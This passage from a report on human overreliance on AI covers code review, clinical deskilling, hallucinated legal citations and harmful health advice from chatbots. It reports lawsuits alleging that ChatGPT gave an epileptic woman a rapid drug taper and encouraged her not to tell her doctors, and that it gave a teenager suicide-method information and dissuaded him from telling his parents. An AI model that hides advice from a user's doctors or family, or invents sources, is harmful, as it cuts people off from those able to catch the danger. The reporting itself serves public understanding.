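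The inequality also explains little about a person whose mind has wandered, because he hasn't considered whether a check is worth the effort.

### Whether better models solve the problem

It is natural to expect the problem to shrink as models improve. But the errors that do harm are mostly those that nobody catches, and their rate depends on people as well as on the model:

undetected errors = error rate × share of errors missed.

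The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Error rate | Share missed | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, careful checking | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Better model, little checking | 3% | 80% | 2.4% |
| Much better model, no checking | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

From the first row to the second, the error rate falls to less than a third of what it was, but people miss four times as large a share of the errors, so slightly more errors get through. A more accurate model reduces undetected errors only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the share missed rises. Because people cannot miss more than 100 percent of errors, undetected errors must fall once the new error rate is below the old rate of undetected errors, which is 2.0 percent in this example. A model with a 1 percent error rate therefore lets fewer errors through with no checking than the weaker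 model did with careful checking.

The user in the earlier example shows why checking might decline without anyone becoming careless. When the error rate is 10 percent, a $30 check saves him $100 on average, so he checks. When it falls to 2 percent, the check saves him only $20, so he stops. If his checks used to miss a fifth of the errors, the rate of undetected errors is 2 percent both before and after the improvement, so he gains some time but other people are no safer.

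It is unclear how often this happens in practice. In the diagram experiment described in the last section, participants' bids rose much less than the tool's success rate did. If people generally react that weakly, their checking may not decline fast enough to cancel out an improvement in the tool. Skitka's students are less reassuring, since they followed most of their aid's wrong directives even though they underestimated its accuracy.

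*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model was accurate and attentive pathologists adopted few of its errors. Pathologists made 5,264 readings with the model's help, and its prediction was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3 percent. In 12 readings, or 0.2 percent of the total, a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting the model's error. That is one in ten of the wrong predictions, a far lower rate than in the experiments with planted errors. Pathologists may be more careful in a trial than in routine work, but the result shows that people don't inevitably miss a high share of errors.

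Human reviewers may add little to an AI's accuracy, both in ordinary use and when the system fails. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised trials, one of them from 2026, in which physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. If the same holds elsewhere, a better model will improve results almost directly, whatever the physician does. But the paper also cites an experiment in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

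If people use a system more, the number of undetected errors can rise even as the error rate falls. For example, 1,000 outputs with a 2 percent rate of undetected errors contain 20 of them, while 3,000 outputs with a 1 percent rate contain 30. The extra outputs also bring benefits, which may outweigh the extra errors. But people also give better models harder tasks, on which the error rate may be as high as it used to be on easier ones. Better models can therefore make a given task much safer without ending overreliance.

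### More output than people can review

Software companies are a good place to look for changes in how people check work, because programmers have long reviewed each other's code. They usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in about ten months. By then, it attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI, according to its own labels.

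The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of developers reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated AI review replaced much of the lost human review, growing from about 19 to about 84 percent of pull requests.

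Developers were not neglecting their duties, though. Combined with the growth in volume, these shares suggest that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, but approvals without comment about doubled. A heavier load raises *c*, as defined above, because every hour spent on one pull request delays the others.

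He and colleagues did not find that code got worse as a result. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely to get a human review, and they received about 9 percent more human comments.

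This is evidence against the worry that less human review quickly lets bad code through. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or many of the human reviews may never have caught much. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, so reverts don't count security holes that nobody has found. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they cannot rule out slower harms, such as code that is harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had no spending limits on AI tools and many new projects.

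*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed pull requests with traceable AI use less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code had fallen to 36 percent of the rate in early 2024, before AI tools left any trace in the data. The rate for other code had also fallen, to 46 percent, so AI authorship alone does not explain the decline, and busy reviewers may be giving all code less attention.

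*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people using AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The opposite was true of work that people had written without AI. Outsiders' work doesn't obviously need less checking when they use AI, although they may have been submitting simpler changes.

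### Losing the skill to check

People can check an AI system's work only if they can still do some of it themselves. The best-known evidence that AI may erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor looks. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centres then used the tool for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

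The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

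Such doctors probably did not forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the tool. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was helping them. That would be a loss of vigilance more than of skill, and it might be easier to reverse.

The drop may also have other causes, because the study was observational and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start saw the largest falls, as one would expect if their early results had been unusually good by chance. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial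 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could strongly affect how much they found. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

One of the study's secondary results fits poorly with the deskilling explanation. In examinations done with AI after its introduction, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. This is also below the earlier 28.4 percent, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If doctors had done worse only because they were working without AI, their results with it should have stayed closer to the earlier rate. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

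Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI may have looked good in earlier randomised trials partly because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. Zhou finds this hard to support without knowing which doctors in those trials had already used AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal" about colonoscopy with AI. The Polish result is a good reason to run a proper trial, but it is too weak to show that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

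The risk may be greater for people who are still learning. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which GPT-4 helped students solve mathematics problems. When the students later worked alone, they did worse than a control group, probably because they had failed to build a skill rather than lost one.

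Losing a skill does not always matter. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people who use calculators may get slower at mental arithmetic, but calculators are highly reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. Language models are less reliable, and people use them for writing, reasoning and judgment, which are also the skills they need to notice that a model's answer is wrong.

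## Court filings and official reports with invented sources

Lawyers and people representing themselves have kept filing court papers that cite invented sources, even though lawyers have had a warning in *Mata v. Avianca* since 2023. This is the best-documented kind of overreliance because judges put their findings in writing.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about hallucinated material. It had 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 212 in mid-July (Jones, *AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025). The total had passed 1,200 by April 2026 (KIOS, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*) and reached 1,600, from 35 countries, by June (The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data,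 found 2,184 on 12 October 2026 (Vaquill, 2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gave 2,203 in the same month, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin says he makes exceptions for some decisions in which the court did not confirm that anyone had used AI. Readers send him many of the cases. Some entries record only a warning or an order to explain, so the total is not a count of punishments.

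Charlotin's list also falls well short of a full count of hallucinations in court filings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons: many errors go unnoticed, courts do not mention every error that is noticed, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. Even so, the list included 17 American decisions from March 31 alone.

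The United States accounts for 1,492 of the 2,184 entries. By Vaquill's count, 885 of these involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Judges have made the same mistake. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that the worldwide list included 16 judges by April 2026.

People without lawyers are the least able to check citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. But money and staff do not prevent the problem. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's oldest firms, apologised to a federal judge for about three dozen errors, some of which it called clerical. A lawyer defending Anthropic in a copyright case had to explain a citation in which Claude,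 Anthropic's own chatbot, had given a real article a false title and false authors.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 percent were citations to cases that do not exist, 26 percent misdescribed real cases and 20 percent were false quotations. The last two kinds take longer to catch because the case turns up in a search, so somebody has to read it to find the error.

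### An appeal with invented witnesses

In 2025 a New Mexico court sentenced Oscar Renee Sandoval to life in prison for murdering the mother of his children. His relatives hired Stephen Aarons, who had practised criminal law for more than 40 years, to handle the appeal. According to 24tv.ua's *Адвоката покарали за використання фальшивих свідчень від ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian summary of an Ars Technica report, Aarons prepared his brief by first using Rev.com to transcribe audio recordings of the trial. He then uploaded the transcript to ChatGPT, using OpenAI's o3 model, along with court documents, some of the exhibits and a list of issues for the appeal.

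Aarons asked ChatGPT for an account of the trial and later told the court that he had presumed it would produce "a bulletproof summary", according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*. The account included testimony from two police officers and two other people who did not exist. It attributed false testimony to three more people, some of it about threats Sandoval had supposedly made. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) adds that the brief misrepresented two of the court's earlier decisions.

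Aarons signed the brief and filed it in August 2025. He told the justices, "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings" (Olaque, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*).

In the Mata filing, Schwartz asked a chatbot for cases without giving it any. Aarons gave a chatbot the trial record and asked for a summary, and it still made up witnesses. The difference matters for other users because summarizing a supplied document sounds much safer. No legal database would have exposed the invented witnesses, since only someone with the trial record could tell who had testified. But Aarons had that record on his computer and could have searched the transcript for the four names in a minute or two. Automatic transcripts often misspell names, so finding no match would not have proved that the witnesses were invented, but it would have given him a reason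 to read further.

The prosecution did have the record, and within weeks it asked the court to strike parts of the brief. In August 2026 the court ordered Aarons to explain himself and heard him on the 21st. He said he had considered the output reliable because lawyers and doctors use AI so widely. He also pointed out that he had misdescribed real cases but had not cited invented ones. Justice C. Shannon Bacon saw no real difference between misdescribing cases and inventing them. In her view, he had either chosen to stay ignorant of a well-known problem or taken a risk.

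On 9 September the court held Aarons in contempt. It ordered him to pay $5,000 to a fund that protects lawyers' clients, referred him to the state's disciplinary board, and barred him from appearing before the court until any disciplinary case ends. The justices objected to his failure to check the material, and they also found that he had shown "a lack of concern for his client". Aarons admitted that he had not told Sandoval about the false material or the contempt proceedings.

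The court also threw out every brief in the appeal and appointed a public defender to start again. It expects to hear the case in its 2026–2027 term. Sandoval had no part in the error and no means of catching it, but it delayed his appeal by about a year.

### Asking an AI system to correct itself

In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana, Jerry Edwards Jr., found that seven quotations in a motion either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. The lawyer had written the motion with Claude. After his law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to fix the errors and filed the new version without reviewing it. Edwards fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion.

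The clerk had learned that particular quotations were false and that Claude invented quotations, but the lawyer acted only on the first point. Schwartz had made a similar mistake when he asked ChatGPT whether a case it had given him was real.

Demir's experiment helps explain why asking again is risky. He took passages from American court opinions that each cited an earlier case, and removed the holding, which is the description of what the earlier case decided. Language models had to pick the right holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, he replaced the right holding on the list with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six chatbot-style models chose a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of those passages. The most cautious of the six scored 88 percent on the ordinary version of the test, where the right holding was always on the list.

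A lawyer who needs a case to support a weak argument is often in the situation Demir created, because such a case may not exist. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the percentages could be lower for a system that spends longer on each answer.

Demir also tried checking answers with a second system, a decision model, which gives a probability for each option and writes no text. The number of wrong citations halved when he accepted the best chatbot-style model's answer only if a decision model agreed. However, the most cautious decision model answered "none of these" for 26 percent of the passages in which the right holding was available, and a person would have to look those up.

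Programs that search for fake citations have similar limits. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and asked AI agents to find them. The best agent, which used OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5, found 84.4 percent of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was 55.0 percent. If both figures cover the same citations, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors. That share should be much lower in ordinary filings, which would make an even larger proportion of the warnings false.

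Tools made for lawyers reduce the risk without removing it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 that found leading legal research products hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Courts rarely learn which tool a lawyer used. Of the 117 American lawyer entries that name one, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, which a firm's ban on ChatGPT alone would not cover.

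### Penalties and rules

The sanctions below come from Vaquill, KIOS, The Straits Times and Bot Mutiny.

| Case | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York | June 2023 | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado | November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Coomer v. Lindell*, Colorado | 2025 | $3,000 for each lawyer |
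| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | December 2025 and March 2026 | About $110,000, including costs |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit | February 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | June 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
| Civil case in northern Mississippi | Mid-2026 | $8,000 across four lawyers, two of them barred from the court for two years |
| *State v. Sandoval*, New Mexico | September 2026 | $5,000, contempt and a bar on appearing |

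The highest penalties have risen a great deal, but the typical penalty has hardly moved. KIOS put the Oregon total at $109,700 and Vaquill put it at $110,204.38, both more than twenty times the fine in *Mata*. Among the 158 American lawyer entries that record a penalty of more than a dollar, the median is $3,000, although nearly all of these entries date from 2025 and 2026. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction such as a suspension, but courts have recently relied more on suspensions and bans, which may worry a lawyer more than a fine that the firm can pay.

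Courts imposed several of the heavier penalties for what lawyers did after somebody noticed the error. In the Oregon case, lawyers deleted fake citations but kept the statements of law that the citations had supported, and the court called this a coverup. In *Crabill*, the lawyer found the problem before a hearing, told nobody, and then falsely blamed an intern. Two federal appeals courts, the Fifth and Ninth Circuits, wrote that the lawyers before them might have been treated more lightly if they had been frank. Such leniency gives lawyers a good reason to confess early, but it does less to make them check before filing, since a lawyer who expects to apologise can expect a small fine.

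*Coomer v. Lindell* shows how hard it can be for a court to learn that a lawyer used AI. Judge Nina Wang found nearly thirty defective citations in a brief for Mike Lindell, the chief executive of MyPillow. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in Defense Filing in Coomer v. Lindell* (2025) reproduces her account of the hearing. Lindell's lawyer first suggested that he had paraphrased a case and added quotation marks by mistake. He then said he had given the citations to a colleague to check. He admitted using generative AI only when Wang asked him directly.

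Judges have issued more than 100 orders about AI, some banning AI-written filings and others requiring lawyers to disclose any use of it. A disclosure can show a clerk which briefs to examine first. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal website Above the Law, told NPR that such rules will soon be useless because AI is becoming part of so much ordinary software that a careful lawyer would have to label everything. The lawyers most likely to comply are probably also the most likely to check their sources.

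Other rules require verification, whatever tool the lawyer used. Wang and another federal judge in Colorado now require it in their cases. Colorado Politics' *‘Lawyers haven’t gotten the message’* (2025) reports that the state's Supreme Court was considering a milder change that would remind lawyers their existing duties apply to AI. One lawyer called the proposal "unobjectionable", because nobody could enforce it, and asked for a signed statement of verification with each filing. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch for its citations, quotations and holdings. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule and decided against it.

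Lawyers already had to read the cases they cite, so a certificate that they have checked their citations adds no new duty. It is useful because lawyers must confirm the check when they file, while they can still do it. No published comparison shows whether courts that require certificates receive fewer fake citations.

### Whether sanctions deter

Willison wrote in 2023 that he expected publicity about the *Mata* case to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but in 2025 he called that naive. Many judges agree. A federal court in Indiana found in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". But judges meet only the lawyers whom earlier sanctions failed to deter, and Charlotin's database likewise doesn't include lawyers who read about *Mata* and began looking up every citation.

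The growth of the database doesn't settle the question either, because several things feed into it:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share containing false material × share that a court notices and discusses × share that reaches the database.

Sanctions mainly affect the share of AI-assisted filings that contain false material, though they may also put some lawyers off using AI. Both the use of AI and the chance of a case being noticed and recorded have probably grown. More people draft with AI, judges and opponents know what to look for, and Charlotin's list is now famous enough that people send him cases. According to his data, hallucinations in court filings rose eightfold in the year to June 2026. If, for illustration, the use of AI had tripled and the chance of a case being noticed and recorded had doubled, those two changes would account for a sixfold rise, and the share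 of AI-assisted filings with false material would need to have grown by only a third.

Newer models do not reliably produce fewer false citations. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 percent were false for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23 percent for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, and 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The documents averaged about 11 citations. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12 percent chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 49 percent chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster, which would lower both chances. Including real cases cited for something they do not say, which the study did not count, would raise them.

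Some evidence suggests that the rise has stopped. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research in which the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Legal Reader counts more American cases in the first half of 2026 (574) than in all of 2025 (526), which is compatible with that decline if the first quarter had unusually many cases. Demir's totals leave 939 cases for all the years before 2026, so the average pace this year is still far above last year's.

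The fall over two quarters is the first result consistent with deterrence, but it could have other causes. People who collect these decisions can take months to find them, so counts for recent quarters tend to be low at first. Lawyers may be using better tools or running citation checkers before they file. Judges may also have stopped writing about an error that has become routine.

Figures for lawyers alone are useful because suspension threatens a lawyer's living but doesn't affect someone representing themselves in a single lawsuit. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026. They rose despite three years of sanctions, but without knowing how many lawyers used AI each year, we can't tell whether the average user became more careful.

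To find out whether sanctions or certification rules reduce false citations, researchers could draw a random sample of filings from each quarter and check every citation by the same method, whether or not a judge had complained. They would need a baseline from before chatbots, because lawyers made citation errors then too, and Liu and colleagues' agent found several in older briefs. They would also need to know which filings used AI, perhaps from an anonymous survey. They could then compare the rate of false citations per AI-assisted filing before and after a court imposed a large sanction or a certification rule, and with the rate in similar courts that had done neither.

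Even effective sanctions would not deter people who do not expect errors. Aarons told Reuters that he had not understood how much AI could hallucinate. If that is true, a larger fine for another lawyer would have helped only if he had heard about it and learned of the risk. Other lawyers know the risk but say they were short of time. 404 Media's *18 lawyers caught using AI explain why they did it* includes one in Indiana who attributed his errors mainly to a three-day deadline. Fines are more likely to deter a lawyer like him, since he could have asked for more time or cited fewer cases.

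### Reports outside court

In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a $440,000 report to the Australian government. The report contained several errors, and Deloitte admitted using generative AI to help produce it, according to a news story quoted by Willison (2025).

When a court filing cites a fake source, the opposing party gains by finding it, and the judge can demand an explanation under oath. A consultant's report usually faces neither check. The client may care more about the conclusions than the footnotes, and later readers tend to assume that somebody has checked them. If an error is found, the remedy depends on the contract. The Australian government could ask for a refund because it had paid for the work, but a citizen affected by a policy based on a faulty report would have no such claim. Charlotin's database covers only courts and tribunals,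 so invented sources are best documented where people already have the strongest reasons to look for them.

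## Health, crisis and consumer advice taken directly from chatbots

Someone who asks a chatbot at home whether a headache is serious usually has no doctor or pharmacist to check the answer before they act on it, whereas a lawyer who cites an invented case faces an opponent who can look it up. The person at home may not know enough to recognise a bad answer. Getting it checked may mean booking an appointment, which is often what they hoped to avoid by asking. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

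### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best of five options for each scenario, ranging from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed conditions that could explain the symptoms in the scenarios.

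Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group free to use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind, which gave 600 responses per group.

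When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, the control group's success rate would be about 47 percent. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. Across all groups, people chose correctly 43 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

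Bean and colleagues write in a summary of their study that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". That is fair for identifying medical conditions. But the chatbots made no measurable difference to how well people decided whether to seek help and how fast, which is usually a patient's most important decision.

### Where the information was lost

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
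|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss came from what people told the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

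The models also made errors of their own. Twice, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the person gave more details. Another model recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

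The second loss, between the conversation and the participant's final answer, was larger. Depending on the model, 66 to 73 percent of conversations included a relevant condition, but fewer than 34.5 percent of final answers did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7 percent were correct, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

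Overreliance was only part of the problem. The transcripts show some participants overrelying by adopting wrong suggestions and others underrelying by dropping correct ones. One participant justified a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident", and another held back a symptom to test the model's answer. Telling people to trust chatbots less would help those who overrely but might harm those who underrely.

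Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted these results. On 236 relevant questions from a standard medical exam benchmark, models sometimes scored above 80 percent on topics where people using them scored below 20 percent. The researchers then had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than people did, and their results for each scenario showed no relationship to those of the human participants. A developer who relied on either test would have expected the chatbots to be much more useful than they were.

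The three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether the people using them will also do better. Asking users more questions could plausibly reduce the first loss, and giving a single clear recommendation could reduce the second. The experiment predates ChatGPT Health, a dedicated space for medical questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026.

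The participants were also healthy people acting out a written description. Somebody in pain might report symptoms more fully than an actor would, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The scenarios mostly involved common conditions, for which an ordinary search works well, so chatbots might do better relative to search on rare ones.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best-documented physical harm is a case of bromide poisoning, reported in the medical journal article *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water staff offered him. He said he distilled his own water and followed several dietary restrictions, and at first mentioned no medicines or supplements.

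A blood test gave a falsely high chloride reading because the laboratory's method registered bromide as chloride. With help from Poison Control, the doctors concluded that the patient probably had bromism, or bromide poisoning. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, so the hospital held him involuntarily. He received fluids and an antipsychotic drug and recovered over three weeks. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

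As he improved, he explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on eating less sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by giving up chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

His doctors never saw the conversation and wrote that they would never know exactly what ChatGPT had told him. Based on the dates, they thought he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, but they thought the answer was probably about some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer. It said that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Answers vary with the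 wording and the earlier conversation, so this test shows only that he could have received such a reply.

The case is hard to classify without the chat log. If ChatGPT recommended bromide as a food ingredient, the man accepted a wrong answer. If it described bromide as a cleaning product, the answer may have been true and he misapplied it. In either case, ChatGPT might have prevented the harm by asking what he planned to do with the chemical. The doctors thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute.

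A single case can't show how often this happens, and people also get bromism from sedatives and dietary supplements, without chatbots. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked for comment, pointed to the company's terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating any condition.

### A lawsuit over an epilepsy drug

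The chat history of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, still exists. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, and City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* notes that no court has ruled on their claims.

Wan had severe epilepsy and took lamotrigine to prevent seizures. After learning that she would lose her job, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing it. The lawsuit alleges that the model GPT-4o drew up a schedule that took her from her full dose to nothing in about 25 days, and that it sometimes encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died around 12 February, about two days after her last dose. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her neurologist told The New York Times that, given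 her history, he would not have considered taking her off the drug.

OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said the model was an older one, no longer available. People with epilepsy can die suddenly even when they take their medication, so a court would still have to decide whether stopping the drug caused her death.

The New York Times reviewed Wan's chats and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. She did not trust it blindly, but she took her doubts to the system that had produced it, as Schwartz did when he asked ChatGPT whether one of its cases was real. In some exchanges, the chatbot reportedly reassured her. Unlike the man with bromism, she had a specialist who knew her history and would have objected. If the allegation about secrecy is correct, the chatbot gave her dangerous advice and also helped keep it from the person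 most likely to recognize the danger.

Bad advice can also cause harm by persuading people to delay medical care. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs.

### Raine v. OpenAI

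Some people turn to chatbots for support in a crisis as well as for information. Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The parents say that ChatGPT encouraged their son, gave him information about suicide methods and dissuaded him from telling them how he felt.

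OpenAI responded in November 2025 that a full reading of the chat history showed that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, ThePrint reported. OpenAI also said that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "improper use", and argued that he had broken its terms by asking about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act".

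Much of what the two sides say could be true at once. A chatbot can direct someone to help a hundred times and still give harmful replies in between, and it can harm a teenager who had been at risk for years before using it. OpenAI accuses the family of quoting selectively, but the logs in its own filing are sealed, so the public cannot judge the full conversations.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI, a move that OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, 2026), the main court order so far, found that the cases were complex and suitable for handling together, and paused them until a judge could be assigned to manage them all. It did not consider whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused anyone's death. In October 2026 lawyers filed four more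 suits that they expected to join the proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### Overreliance or defective design

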